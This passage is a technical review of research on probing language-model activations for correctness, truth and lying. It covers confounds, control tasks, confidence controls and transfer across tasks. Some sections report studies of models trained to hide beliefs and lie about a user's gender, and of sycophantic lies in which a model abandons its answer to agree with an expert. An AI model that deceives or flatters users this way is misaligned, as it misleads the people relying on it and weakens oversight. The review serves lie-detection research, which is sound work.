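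Ouro repeats its layers, so Kirin could read the same layer at four stages of the computation. The probe had a different task here, which was to pick the best of several finished answers, where chance was 28 per cent. At layer 8, its accuracy was 40 per cent on the first loop, 56 per cent on the second and 63 per cent on the third. The first figure is only 6 points above a control with shuffled labels, which also scored above chance for reasons Kirin could not find.

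A probe trained on the first loop scored between 11 and 21 points lower on the fourth loop than a probe trained there. At layers 16 and 24, however, a probe trained on the fourth loop did about as well on the first loop as one trained there. Kirin's explanation is that the direction is largely the same in every loop, but the first loop's weak signal gives a poor estimate of it. Researchers who find that a probe fails to transfer should therefore test transfer the other way before concluding that there are two representations.

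*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) follows activations through the layers of ordinary models as they process a candidate answer. "Trajectory" refers to this path from layer to layer, not to a series of written reasoning steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes for factual errors worked best at layers 12 to 16 of 32. How well they worked varied much more than which layers were best. At layer 14, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on one set of factual completions and 0.61 on another, although the wrong answers in both sets were made by changing a single fact.

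The study's detector combines the activations at selected layers with the changes between layers. After training on one reasoning benchmark, it beat a linear probe by 10 to 21 percentage points on the others, so a single projection at one layer misses useful information. But on all three sets of factual completions, choosing the candidate that the model rated most likely gave the right answer more often than using the detector.

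## What else the score may be tracking

A probe trained on right and wrong answers learns whatever separates them in the training data. Among other differences, right answers tend to come from easier questions, concern better-known people and places, and have higher output probabilities. A direction that tracks any of these properties will also separate right from wrong in new answers of the same kind, so held-out accuracy alone doesn't show which property the probe has learned.

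### Six properties that go with correctness

| Property | Why it goes with correctness | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Models are right more often when they give their answer a high probability | Compare answers that have the same output probability |
| Question difficulty | Easy questions get more right answers | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
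| Familiarity of a person or place | Models have read more about famous ones | Ask easy and hard questions about the same person |
| Answer length | Wrong answers may ramble or hedge | Match the lengths, and report the AUROC of length alone |
| Wording | False statements may contain odd combinations of words | Train a classifier on word counts, and test the probe on rewordings |
| Common belief | Most of what people believe about simple facts is true | Include unpopular truths and popular falsehoods |

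Comparing answers to the same question, as Kirin did, takes the least work of these controls. It also keeps the question's wording and the fame of its subject fixed, although the answers can still differ in length and confidence.

Prompts matched on one property often still differ in another. Nabi matched prompts by length, and a classifier using counts of individual words still did nearly as well as the probe. This shows that wording is enough to explain the probe's accuracy, but the probe may be using something else. To find out, a researcher needs examples on which the two explanations predict different scores.

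Statements where truth and common belief differ can be rare. Suppose a dataset has 500 true and 500 false statements, and most people believe 95 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. A probe that tracked only common belief would be 95 per cent accurate, and its errors would be exactly the 50 statements where truth and common belief differ.

In a dataset, correct answers can also tend to be unpopular. On TruthfulQA, the popular answer is usually false. The direction Armstrong and colleagues fitted did far better there than log-probability, but a direction that favoured unpopular answers could also do well. Adding ordinary questions, where the popular answer is right, would distinguish the two.

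### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes of grammar. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random-label task.

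To test a correctness probe, a researcher could toss a coin for each person in a set of trivia questions and label every question about that person with the result. Suppose the probe is 90 per cent accurate on correctness and 85 per cent accurate on the coin labels for new questions about the same people. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 points, and it may simply have learned which people the model tends to answer questions about correctly.

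Shuffling the labels of individual questions wouldn't reveal this, because no probe can predict independently shuffled labels on held-out questions. The probe would score about 50 per cent however much it can memorise.

Control tasks do not rule out any property in the table that varies with correctness for reasons other than memorised words or names. Their random labels are unrelated to output confidence, so a probe that detects only confidence will do badly on them and well on the real labels, giving it high selectivity. Carmichael therefore proposes a stricter standard, that activations should add information the output doesn't already provide.

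### Subtracting output confidence

Carmichael's finding that confidence accounts for 60.3 per cent of the probe signal comes from next-token prediction on Wikipedia text. The quantity of interest is the model's loss on each token, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Loss is related to answer correctness, but a model can have a low loss on text that repeats a common falsehood.

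The method controls for confidence twice. Before training the probe, Carmichael fits a regression that predicts each token's loss from the highest probability in the model's output and the length of the activation vector. Tokens with a higher loss than predicted are labeled 1, and the rest are labeled 0. A linear probe is then trained to predict these labels from activations in the middle of the network.

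On held-out tokens, Carmichael converts the probe's scores, the losses and the two controls to ranks. The next step is to subtract from the scores and losses whatever the controls predict, and to correlate the remainders. With one control c, this partial correlation between score s and loss y is

r(s, y given c) = [r(s, y) − r(s, c) × r(y, c)] / √([1 − r(s, c)²] × [1 − r(y, c)²])

The next table gives the correlation for three models. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

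| Controls | GPT-2, 124M parameters | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Highest probability and activation length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same, plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

For GPT-2, the two standard controls reduce the correlation by 43.8 per cent, the smallest reduction among the 14 models. The largest is 75.8 per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages are higher if we square the correlations, as is usual when measuring shared variance. The reduction for GPT-2 is then 68 per cent.

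The choice of label also partly explains the large reduction. Whenever the model's top guess is the actual next token, p is the highest probability in the output, so the loss is an exact function of one of the controls. Answer correctness doesn't have this mathematical link to confidence, so controlling for confidence might remove a larger or smaller share of a correctness probe's signal.

#### What remains

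The remaining signal might still be recoverable from the output in a more complicated way. Carmichael tested this by training a small neural network to predict loss from the final layer's activations, which the model uses to compute its output probabilities. Adding the network's predictions as another control left a correlation of 0.140 for GPT-2 and essentially zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

The correlation can differ greatly between models of similar size. With the standard controls, it was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B. It can also fall during training, as it did in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, from 0.314 early on to 0.106 at the end, while the model's predictions kept improving. So learning to predict well doesn't automatically produce a signal beyond confidence.

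Scores from probes trained with different random seeds usually had correlations above 0.9. This shows that the fitting procedure is stable, but it isn't evidence of a single internal variable, since repeated fits to the same mix of cues would also produce correlated scores.

Carmichael also applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to three question-answering tests. The probe and output confidence each flagged 20 per cent of answers. In seven of the nine combinations of model and test, between 10.9 and 13.4 per cent of all errors were ones that only the probe had flagged.

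Even a random ranking will flag some errors that confidence misses. In the language-modelling test on GPT-2, the expected figure for a random ranking was 13.0 per cent at the same flag rate. Carmichael didn't compute this baseline for the question-answering tests, so those tests don't establish that the probe is useful for question answering. On fluent, confident falsehoods from TruthfulQA, the probes had AUROCs of just 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568 on the three models.

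#### Confidence as a part of correctness

Subtracting confidence makes sense if confidence is a nuisance variable that merely correlates with correctness. But if a model has an internal estimate of whether it is right, that estimate probably affects its output probabilities, which would make confidence a second readout of the variable the probe is meant to find.

Suppose a model has one such variable. It has a correlation of 0.7 with the probe's score, 0.7 with actual correctness and 0.9 with output confidence, and these three have nothing else in common. The score then has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with correctness. Confidence has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with each of them. After controlling for confidence, the correlation between score and correctness is

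(0.49 − 0.63²) / (1 − 0.63²) ≈ 0.15

The control removed more than two thirds of the correlation even though the probe was detecting the right variable. A 60 per cent reduction is therefore compatible with a coherent axis.

Whether to subtract confidence depends on the purpose. Subtracting it is appropriate for an error detector that will be used alongside output probabilities, because the developer needs to know what the probe adds. Someone asking whether the model has an internal variable for correctness should report results with and without the subtraction, and look closely at high-confidence errors and low-confidence right answers, where confidence and correctness don't match.

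### Whether activations hold knowledge that outputs don't

If activations contain information about correctness that no output score can match, confidence can't be the whole explanation. *Inside-Out* makes the most careful case that they do. For each question, it measures how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. This is an AUROC for a single question, so the question's difficulty and the fame of its subject can't produce a high value.

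One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", making eight right-wrong pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Its probability of saying yes when asked whether each answer was correct ranked five correctly. A linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

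The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. They compared the probe with three output scores: the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's judgment when asked directly.

The probe did best in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its score was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best output method (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma, 48 for Mistral and 14 for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 per cent.

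#### How well the study controls for other explanations

If researchers label whatever answers a model gives, right answers come mostly from topics the model handles well and wrong ones from topics it handles badly. A probe might then learn only to tell these topics apart. To guard against this common confound, *Inside-Out* trains mainly on questions that the model answered correctly by default, and pairs each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model.

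The training and test questions also had no people, books or companies in common. Classifiers trained on word features or averaged word embeddings correctly classified 50.5 and 49.8 per cent of test answers, compared with 64.0 per cent for the probe. Wording and memorised facts therefore explain little of the probe's success.

Likelihood is harder to exclude. The right answers in training were also the model's default answers, so the probe could have learned to favour answers the model was likely to give. But the probe sometimes ranked a right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A probe that tracked only likelihood wouldn't do this.

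A remaining weakness is that the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores had no training. The study defines hidden knowledge as an advantage over every possible output score but tests only three. A classifier trained on several output scores together, or a better way of asking the model, could narrow the gap. This is a serious possibility because asking the model directly already did much better than the other two output scores and was the main reason for Llama's small gap.

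The probe's practical benefit was also modest. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. A perfect choice would have reached 44.3 per cent.

#### An earlier explanation of the disagreement

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined why probes and outputs disagree. They distinguished confabulation, where the output is confident but the probe is uncertain, from deception, where both are confident in opposite answers. They called it heterogeneity when probes and outputs do better on different inputs. In many cases, probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, rather than because they gave more answers that were both confident and correct.

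Better calibration can't directly explain why the probe outperforms the model's direct judgment in *Inside-Out*, since rescaling the scores for a question doesn't change their ranking. Part of the gap could arise because the two make different mistakes. If so, combining them should beat either alone, and the probe's lead would reflect different information rather than more knowledge.

#### More realistic false statements

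The size of any advantage also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got nearly the same results. For Llama 2 at layer 16, average accuracy was 82.8 per cent, against 83.0 in the original. The same classifier reached only 54 per cent on activations from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, so topic and wording alone were not enough to identify the answers.

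Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by inserting a random wrong value into a true sentence, so many were absurd, such as claims that zebras fly or that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34. A classifier could do well on these by detecting improbable sentences.

Servedio and colleagues therefore built false statements that were likely under the model being tested. They put every alternative value into the sentence and measured its perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. They then sampled false versions, favoring those with low perplexity. If the true version wasn't among the more likely candidates, they dropped the fact, assuming the model hadn't learned it.

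This makes the test harder, but it doesn't fully separate truth from plausibility. The filter guarantees that the remaining true statements are fairly likely, but some of the sampled false ones may still be unlikely. Comparing true and false statements with equal perplexity would be a stricter control.

Servedio and colleagues also created a dataset from models' own answers to questions. They concluded that their results partly confirm the earlier findings, but that generalising to model-written answers remains difficult. High accuracy on template sentences is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to recognise its own errors. This is consistent with *Inside-Out*, where the probe was trained on model-written answers.

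### When the labels don't match what the model knows

Even a plausible statement can have a true-or-false label that doesn't match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that learned nothing about Bissau has no basis for representing the statement as false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third category for statements that a model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts.

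One study introduced datasets about cities, medicines and word definitions. Each contained true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." In tests on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary true-or-false probes often gave confident scores to the invented statements. The study also includes examples of confident scores on fragments such as "The city of", which don't yet make a claim.

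These checks are useful because a score that measured the model's support for a statement should not lean toward true or false in either case. The failures show that a high score on an unfamiliar kind of input can't be read as belief. They are weaker evidence about how the probes score true and false statements, since the probes were trained only to separate those two classes.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also dispute that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis. They trained one direction to separate true statements from everything else, and another to separate false statements from everything else. They argue that if there were a single axis, the two directions should be nearly opposite, with a cosine close to −1. The measured cosines were less negative, especially for the more accurate probe.

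The third class alone could produce this result. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3). True and false statements differ only along the first axis. With three classes of equal size, the difference-of-means direction is (1.5, −1.5) for "true against the rest" and (−1.5, −1.5) for "false against the rest". These directions are perpendicular because both point away from the invented statements.

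The second axis might represent a lack of knowledge or only strange spelling, because the invented statements all contain made-up names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation as stand-ins for what models don't know. A better test would use statements about real but very obscure towns, or rarely recorded facts about well-known ones.

#### Test models with uncertain beliefs

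Labels are even harder to establish in research on lying because they depend on what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky isn't green. Training might instead have changed its belief or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex.

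Researchers often test lie detectors on models trained to hide a fact or a goal. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs attributed to them. Without better evidence, both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors are hard to interpret, although the survey didn't show that the beliefs were absent.

Cooney and colleagues tested models trained to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They asked for translations into French, where "I was pleased" has different forms for men and women. In an earlier set of models, the version trained to assume a woman still assumed a man 23 per cent of the time. Cooney and colleagues trained new models, which used the intended gender in 60 per cent of cases on one base model and 78 per cent on another. Even a perfectly consistent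 model needn't reach 100 per cent, since some translations don't have to mark gender.

They then tested four detectors on 13 such models with seven different hidden behaviours. One was a linear probe trained on activations from prompts that encouraged honesty or deception. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but 0.52, close to chance, on the trained models. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold.

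Wrong labels could lower these figures even for a perfect detector, which would have a balanced accuracy of 0.85 if 30 per cent of the statements labelled as lies were sincere. Label errors probably aren't the main reason for this probe's failure, though, because it was also near chance when untrained models were instructed to hide the user's gender.

A probe applied after the model was asked "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on that instructed version, compared with a median of 0.65 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues consider this consistent with training itself making the lies harder to detect.

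Finding out what a model really believes is already a form of lie detection, so checking a belief is circular. Cooney and colleagues relied on the models' written reasoning and removed training examples in which it didn't clearly show the hidden belief. An AI judge that read this reasoning was the best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this selection of examples favoured it.

### What the conceptual objections exclude

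Some objections would apply even with perfect labels. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued that even if language models have beliefs, the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues were unlikely to measure them, because properties other than truth can satisfy the same training objective.

The objective of Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method is fully satisfied if, for each question, the probe gives one of the two completions a probability of 1 and the other 0. A probe that tracks which answer is true can do this, but so can one that tracks which answer most people would give. Training on correctness labels rules out the second probe only if the training data include questions that most people get wrong.

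This objection means that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to infer that the model represents truth. The model may still do so, and Levinstein and Herrmann reject several arguments that language models can't have beliefs. Researchers can test the alternatives one by one, because a probe that tracked any one of them would make errors on particular statements. They can't rule out every conceivable property, but that limit applies to any measurement of something hidden. A property that matches correctness on all the relevant questions would work just as well for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers.

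Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, uses self-reference to argue that no definable probe can be exactly right about a language rich enough to describe that probe. An example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe scores it as false, and if it is false, the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument adapts Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences.

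Allowing scores between 0 and 1 gives the simplest case, "This sentence is not true", a consistent score of 0.5, since its score x must equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" still has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0.

Jansma tried the idea on Qwen3.5-4B with a probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94 per cent of 36 held-out sentences correctly but gave erratic scores to paradoxical ones. It scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone wasn't the problem.

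The argument shows that no probe can classify every English sentence correctly, but it doesn't limit accuracy on sentences that don't mention the probe. A trivia question about Darwin's birth year, for example, can't produce the paradox. The argument also applies to non-linear probes and to classifiers that don't use activations, so it isn't evidence about whether a model represents correctness along one direction.

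## Tests on new tasks and domains

If many readouts of correctness share one internal axis, a probe trained on trivia should also rank answers about chemistry or arithmetic by correctness. If the probe only combines cues that happen to work for trivia, it should do no better than chance elsewhere. Tests on unfamiliar data therefore distinguish the two hypotheses better than held-out questions of the same kind, but they aren't conclusive. A probe can transfer badly even if a shared axis exists, and a probe with broad enough training data can do well everywhere without one.

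### How a probe can miss a shared axis

Suppose every dataset contains the same correctness axis, with a d-prime of 1.2, and the training set also contains an unrelated cue with a d-prime of 2, such as a style of wording that is more common in right answers. The best probe weights the two in proportion to their d-primes and reaches a combined d-prime of 2.3 and an AUROC of 0.95 on the training data.

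In a new dataset where the cue has nothing to do with correctness, it only adds noise. The d-prime falls to

1.2² / √(1.2² + 2²) ≈ 0.62

and the AUROC to 0.67, although the axis alone would still give 0.80. If the cue goes with wrong answers in the new dataset, the numerator becomes 1.2² − 2². The d-prime is then −1.1 and the AUROC is 0.22, so the probe usually ranks wrong answers above right ones. A reversed score is therefore compatible with a shared axis at full strength.

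Success can mislead too, because a cue such as a person's fame can help with both trivia and birth years.

A simple check is whether a classifier that uses only the wording transfers as well as the probe does. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran this check on the transfer tests of Marks and Tegmark. Garg trained classifiers on the words and character sequences of the original statements, without using a language model, and applied them unchanged to the new ones. The table compares their accuracy with that of the published difference-of-means probes.

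| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Locations of cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Locations of cities | The same, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" comparisons | "Smaller than" comparisons | 0% | 7% | 55% |

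The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes detect a property common to both tasks. The sentences about comparing numbers and translating Spanish share almost no vocabulary, and the wording classifiers did no better than chance. The common property could be truth, but it could also be common belief or the probability the model assigns to a sentence.

A classifier trained only on the wording of "larger than" statements labelled 99 per cent of held-out statements from that dataset correctly, presumably because "larger than" comparisons that start with a big number tend to be true. "Smaller than" comparisons that start with a big number tend to be false, so the same classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, as the last row shows. The 13B model's probe did almost as badly, which may mean that it had learned the size of the numbers.

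### Negation and the choice of layer

Negation was an early example of this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier lost roughly 20 per cent of its accuracy on negated sentences. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation based on two directions that together separate true from false statements. The direction g separates them in the same way in affirmative and negated sentences, while q separates them in opposite ways.

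In affirmative sentences, the difference between true and false statements is then proportional to g + q, and in negated ones to g − q. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences has the direction g + q. The gap that it measures between true and false negated sentences is proportional to

(g + q)·(g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

The probe transfers to negated sentences if g is longer than q, performs at chance on them if the two are equally long, and ranks them backwards if q is longer.

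Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found all three outcomes. At layer 7, q explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and g about 9 per cent. Probes from layers 4 to 10 trained on sentences such as "The city of Boston is in the United States" had AUROCs near 0 on the negated versions. At layer 12, g and q explained about 33 per cent each. A few layers later, g dominated and the probes transferred well. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage of the model's processing rather than a fixed way of storing truth.

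The early reversal probably occurs because these layers represent whether the city and country belong together. Boston and Australia don't, so "The city of Boston is not in Australia" is a true statement about a mismatched pair. Accuracy on affirmative sentences did not reveal this problem, since it was already almost perfect at layer 8.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute probes' success on negated statements to the capability of the language model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a lenient standard. The probes transferred on no topics with Llama-2-7B, four each with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model.

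The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found g and q about equally strong. Bao and colleagues chose that layer because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their spread, but a layer can separate the training statements well and still mix truth with polarity. Comparing models by capability would require testing each at many layers.

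Bao and colleagues also repeated a basic probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights, depending on the type of probe, and 1.00 with the trained weights, so the model acquired whatever the direction tracks during training.

### From statements to questions and conversations

Probes trained on simple statements also work on some question-answering tasks. Bao and colleagues trained a probe only on statements, then used it to classify 20 answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B for each TriviaQA question. Keeping only the answers classified as true raised accuracy from 55.3 to 64.1 per cent and retained 80.3 per cent of the answers. These figures imply that the probe accepted 93 per cent of the right answers but rejected only 35 per cent of the wrong ones. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with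 equal spread, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78.

This AUROC is good for a probe trained without any questions. But the test pooled answers to easy and hard questions, so a probe that tracked the model's familiarity with each question could have produced the same result. With 20 answers per question, comparing answers to the same question could have ruled this out.

The probes also ranked answers better than chance when the relevant facts were in the prompt instead of the model's memory. Examples in the prompt usually helped, and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, getting some of those examples wrong made almost no difference. The probes' scores thus seem to depend on the final question and answer, and very little on whether the earlier examples are correct.

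#### Instructions

Adding a question to the prompt can change which tasks share a direction. Poulis and colleagues gave their model either a bare statement or the same statement preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". Probes trained on the two formats pointed in quite different directions, even when the statements were identical. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to facts about cities when the statements were bare, but almost perfectly to the simpler city facts when the question was added.

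The instruction may make the model compute a common verdict. The activation is taken just before the model answers, so the probe may detect an upcoming "yes" or "no". Probes had similar directions whether the instruction asked for "true or false" or invited a yes-or-no answer, so the signal isn't tied to one answer word. A shared verdict would still be a coherent variable, but it would follow the model's judgment even when that judgment was wrong. Testing the probe on statements that the model misjudges would show whether it tracks the model's verdict or actual correctness.

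The instruction did not help with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". Probes trained on these statements had an AUROC of about 1.0 when the list contained two cities and about 0.75 when it contained five, and most of the drop came between two and three cities. A probe trained on two-city lists reached only about 0.6 on five-city lists. If the model can't count the cities without writing out its reasoning, there is no correct verdict for a probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the model's own performance to future work, so the result is weak evidence about whether facts and counting share an axis.

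#### The position of the lie

A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed true and false statements in scripted conversations and took activations at the last token. Probes trained on plain statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with the lie, but poorly when harmless small talk followed it.

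Probes transferred much better from short to long conversations when every conversation ended with a fixed request to consider whether it contained a lie. A control request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the improvement came from giving every conversation the same ending and part from directing the model's attention back to the lie. Transfer may have failed earlier because the last token contained little information about a lie several sentences before it, so that failure was not evidence that long conversations have a separate truth direction.

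These tests removed any overall shift between formats by centring the activations separately for each format and topic. They show that the direction transferred, but a detector would still need a suitable threshold for each new format.

### Separate directions for seven tasks

The results so far mostly concern statements that the model didn't write. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports much less transfer when probes predict the correctness of models' own answers. The study used seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA for general knowledge, SQuAD for reading comprehension, BioASQ for biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K for mathematics. Another language model graded the answers against reference answers. The main results come from logistic-regression probes at the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, on the token that ends the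 answer. An earlier layer, the preceding token and two other models gave similar results.

Probes transferred between the general-knowledge datasets but usually lost much of their accuracy elsewhere. Similarly, the trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked for cities and birth years but not for GSM8K. The cosine similarity between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

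"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these cosines. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 would mean that the probes share something, perhaps a small component of correctness or some property of activations that affects every probe.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that sets most of them to zero. The sparse probes performed as well as the ordinary ones. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15 per cent of the coordinates they used, compared with more than 30 per cent for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Low overlap does not necessarily mean that the tasks have separate signals, because when several coordinates contain nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep only a few, and small differences between datasets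 can change which ones it keeps.

#### Training on the other six tasks

A more demanding test was to train one probe on six tasks and apply it to the seventh. If all the tasks shared an axis, the varied training data should have helped the probe find it, because cues specific to one task would not help with the others. In every case, the probe still performed well below one trained on the target task.

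The researchers tried two ways to improve transfer. The first restricted the probe to weighted combinations of the six other tasks' directions, and it also performed worse than a probe trained on the target task. The second replaced the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and a component that chose between them for each input. It did no better than the linear probe, even when the researchers used results on the target task to choose its settings. The poor transfer is therefore unlikely to be just a limitation of linear classifiers.

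Training on all seven tasks worked much better. The joint probe performed about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, and only slightly worse than each task's own probe. The match between the joint probe and the sum is evidence for separate directions only together with the low cosines and the failure on tasks left out of training. Azizian and colleagues argue that the match supports orthogonality because overlapping directions would have interfered with one another in the sum, but seven identical directions would not interfere either, since their sum would point the same way.

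The failure causes practical problems even when the detector can still rank answers to some extent. The researchers wanted a detector that would accept no more than 30 per cent of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default threshold, it accepted 34 per cent on average, but at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of cases. A much more cautious method of setting thresholds reduced the average to 9 per cent, but the detector then accepted only 24 per cent of the right answers.

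### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests transfer more broadly and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its main model is Llama-3.3-70B, and its datasets cover five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical (facts about the world)
- logical (what follows from what)
- fictional (facts within a story, such as Peter Pan's ability to fly)
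- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the datasets they were trained on and transferred well among the five. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also transferred to some earlier tests of deception in which the model had written the responses.

The probes failed on two new datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers first asked science and mathematics questions without context to establish the model's answer. They then added a fake biography of an expert who preferred a particular option. In the deceptive cases, the expert preferred a different answer and the model switched to it. In the honest cases, the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the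 expert in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

This failure applies to correctness as well as honesty. In one version of the dataset, the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so every honest answer was right and every sycophantic answer was wrong. The results were much the same. If one axis represented the correctness of any statement in any context, probes for factual truth should have done better. The format may also have contributed, because the new answers were choices among exam options instead of complete factual sentences.

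In the other dataset, where the model has to pretend to be dishonest, the labels follow the user's expectation, so a true statement counts as a lie. On this dataset, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations should have one near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truth had AUROCs between these values. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Some reversal is unsurprising, because the probe was trained with false statements labeled as honest.

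When the researchers trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one, about as well as the best single-dataset probes. They conclude that a domain-general direction exists and that training on one domain doesn't reliably find it. They hypothesize that general directions coexist with others that work for only one or a few domains. They support this with experiments that erase directions, but separate steering experiments gave more mixed results for the general direction.

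The joint direction can't represent literal truth, because the probe has to give high scores to true statements in the ordinary datasets and to false ones when the user has asked for dishonesty. The direction could track something closer to honesty, or it could be a sum of directions for different datasets.

#### Before and after chat training

The separation between sycophancy and other kinds of truth seems to depend partly on post-training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares base models with their chat versions. Probes trained on the ordinary truth datasets, without the ethical one, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also more similar in the base models.

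The study suggests that this change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't test this, since chat training changes many things at once. In two Qwen models, the directions moved apart only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on large weights. The results do show that the same datasets can share more of a direction in one version of a model than in another, so failure to transfer isn't a fixed property of a type of data.

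### Including a domain is different from leaving it out

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a probe can succeed on every domain in its training data without detecting anything the domains share. For example, three domains could each have their own direction for correctness, orthogonal to the other two. Each direction has a d-prime of 4 in its own domain and 0 in the others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

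Add the three unit-length directions and divide by √3 so that the sum also has length one. In the first domain, only the first direction separates right from wrong answers, and it makes up 1/√3 of the sum. The d-prime is therefore

4/√3 ≈ 2.3

By symmetry, the result is the same in the other two domains. One direction gives an AUROC of about 0.95 in every domain, although the domains share no representation of correctness. The next table compares this case with a single axis that has a d-prime of 4 in every domain.

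| Domains in the probe's training data | AUROC on the target, separate directions | AUROC on the target, shared axis |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0.998 | 0.998 |
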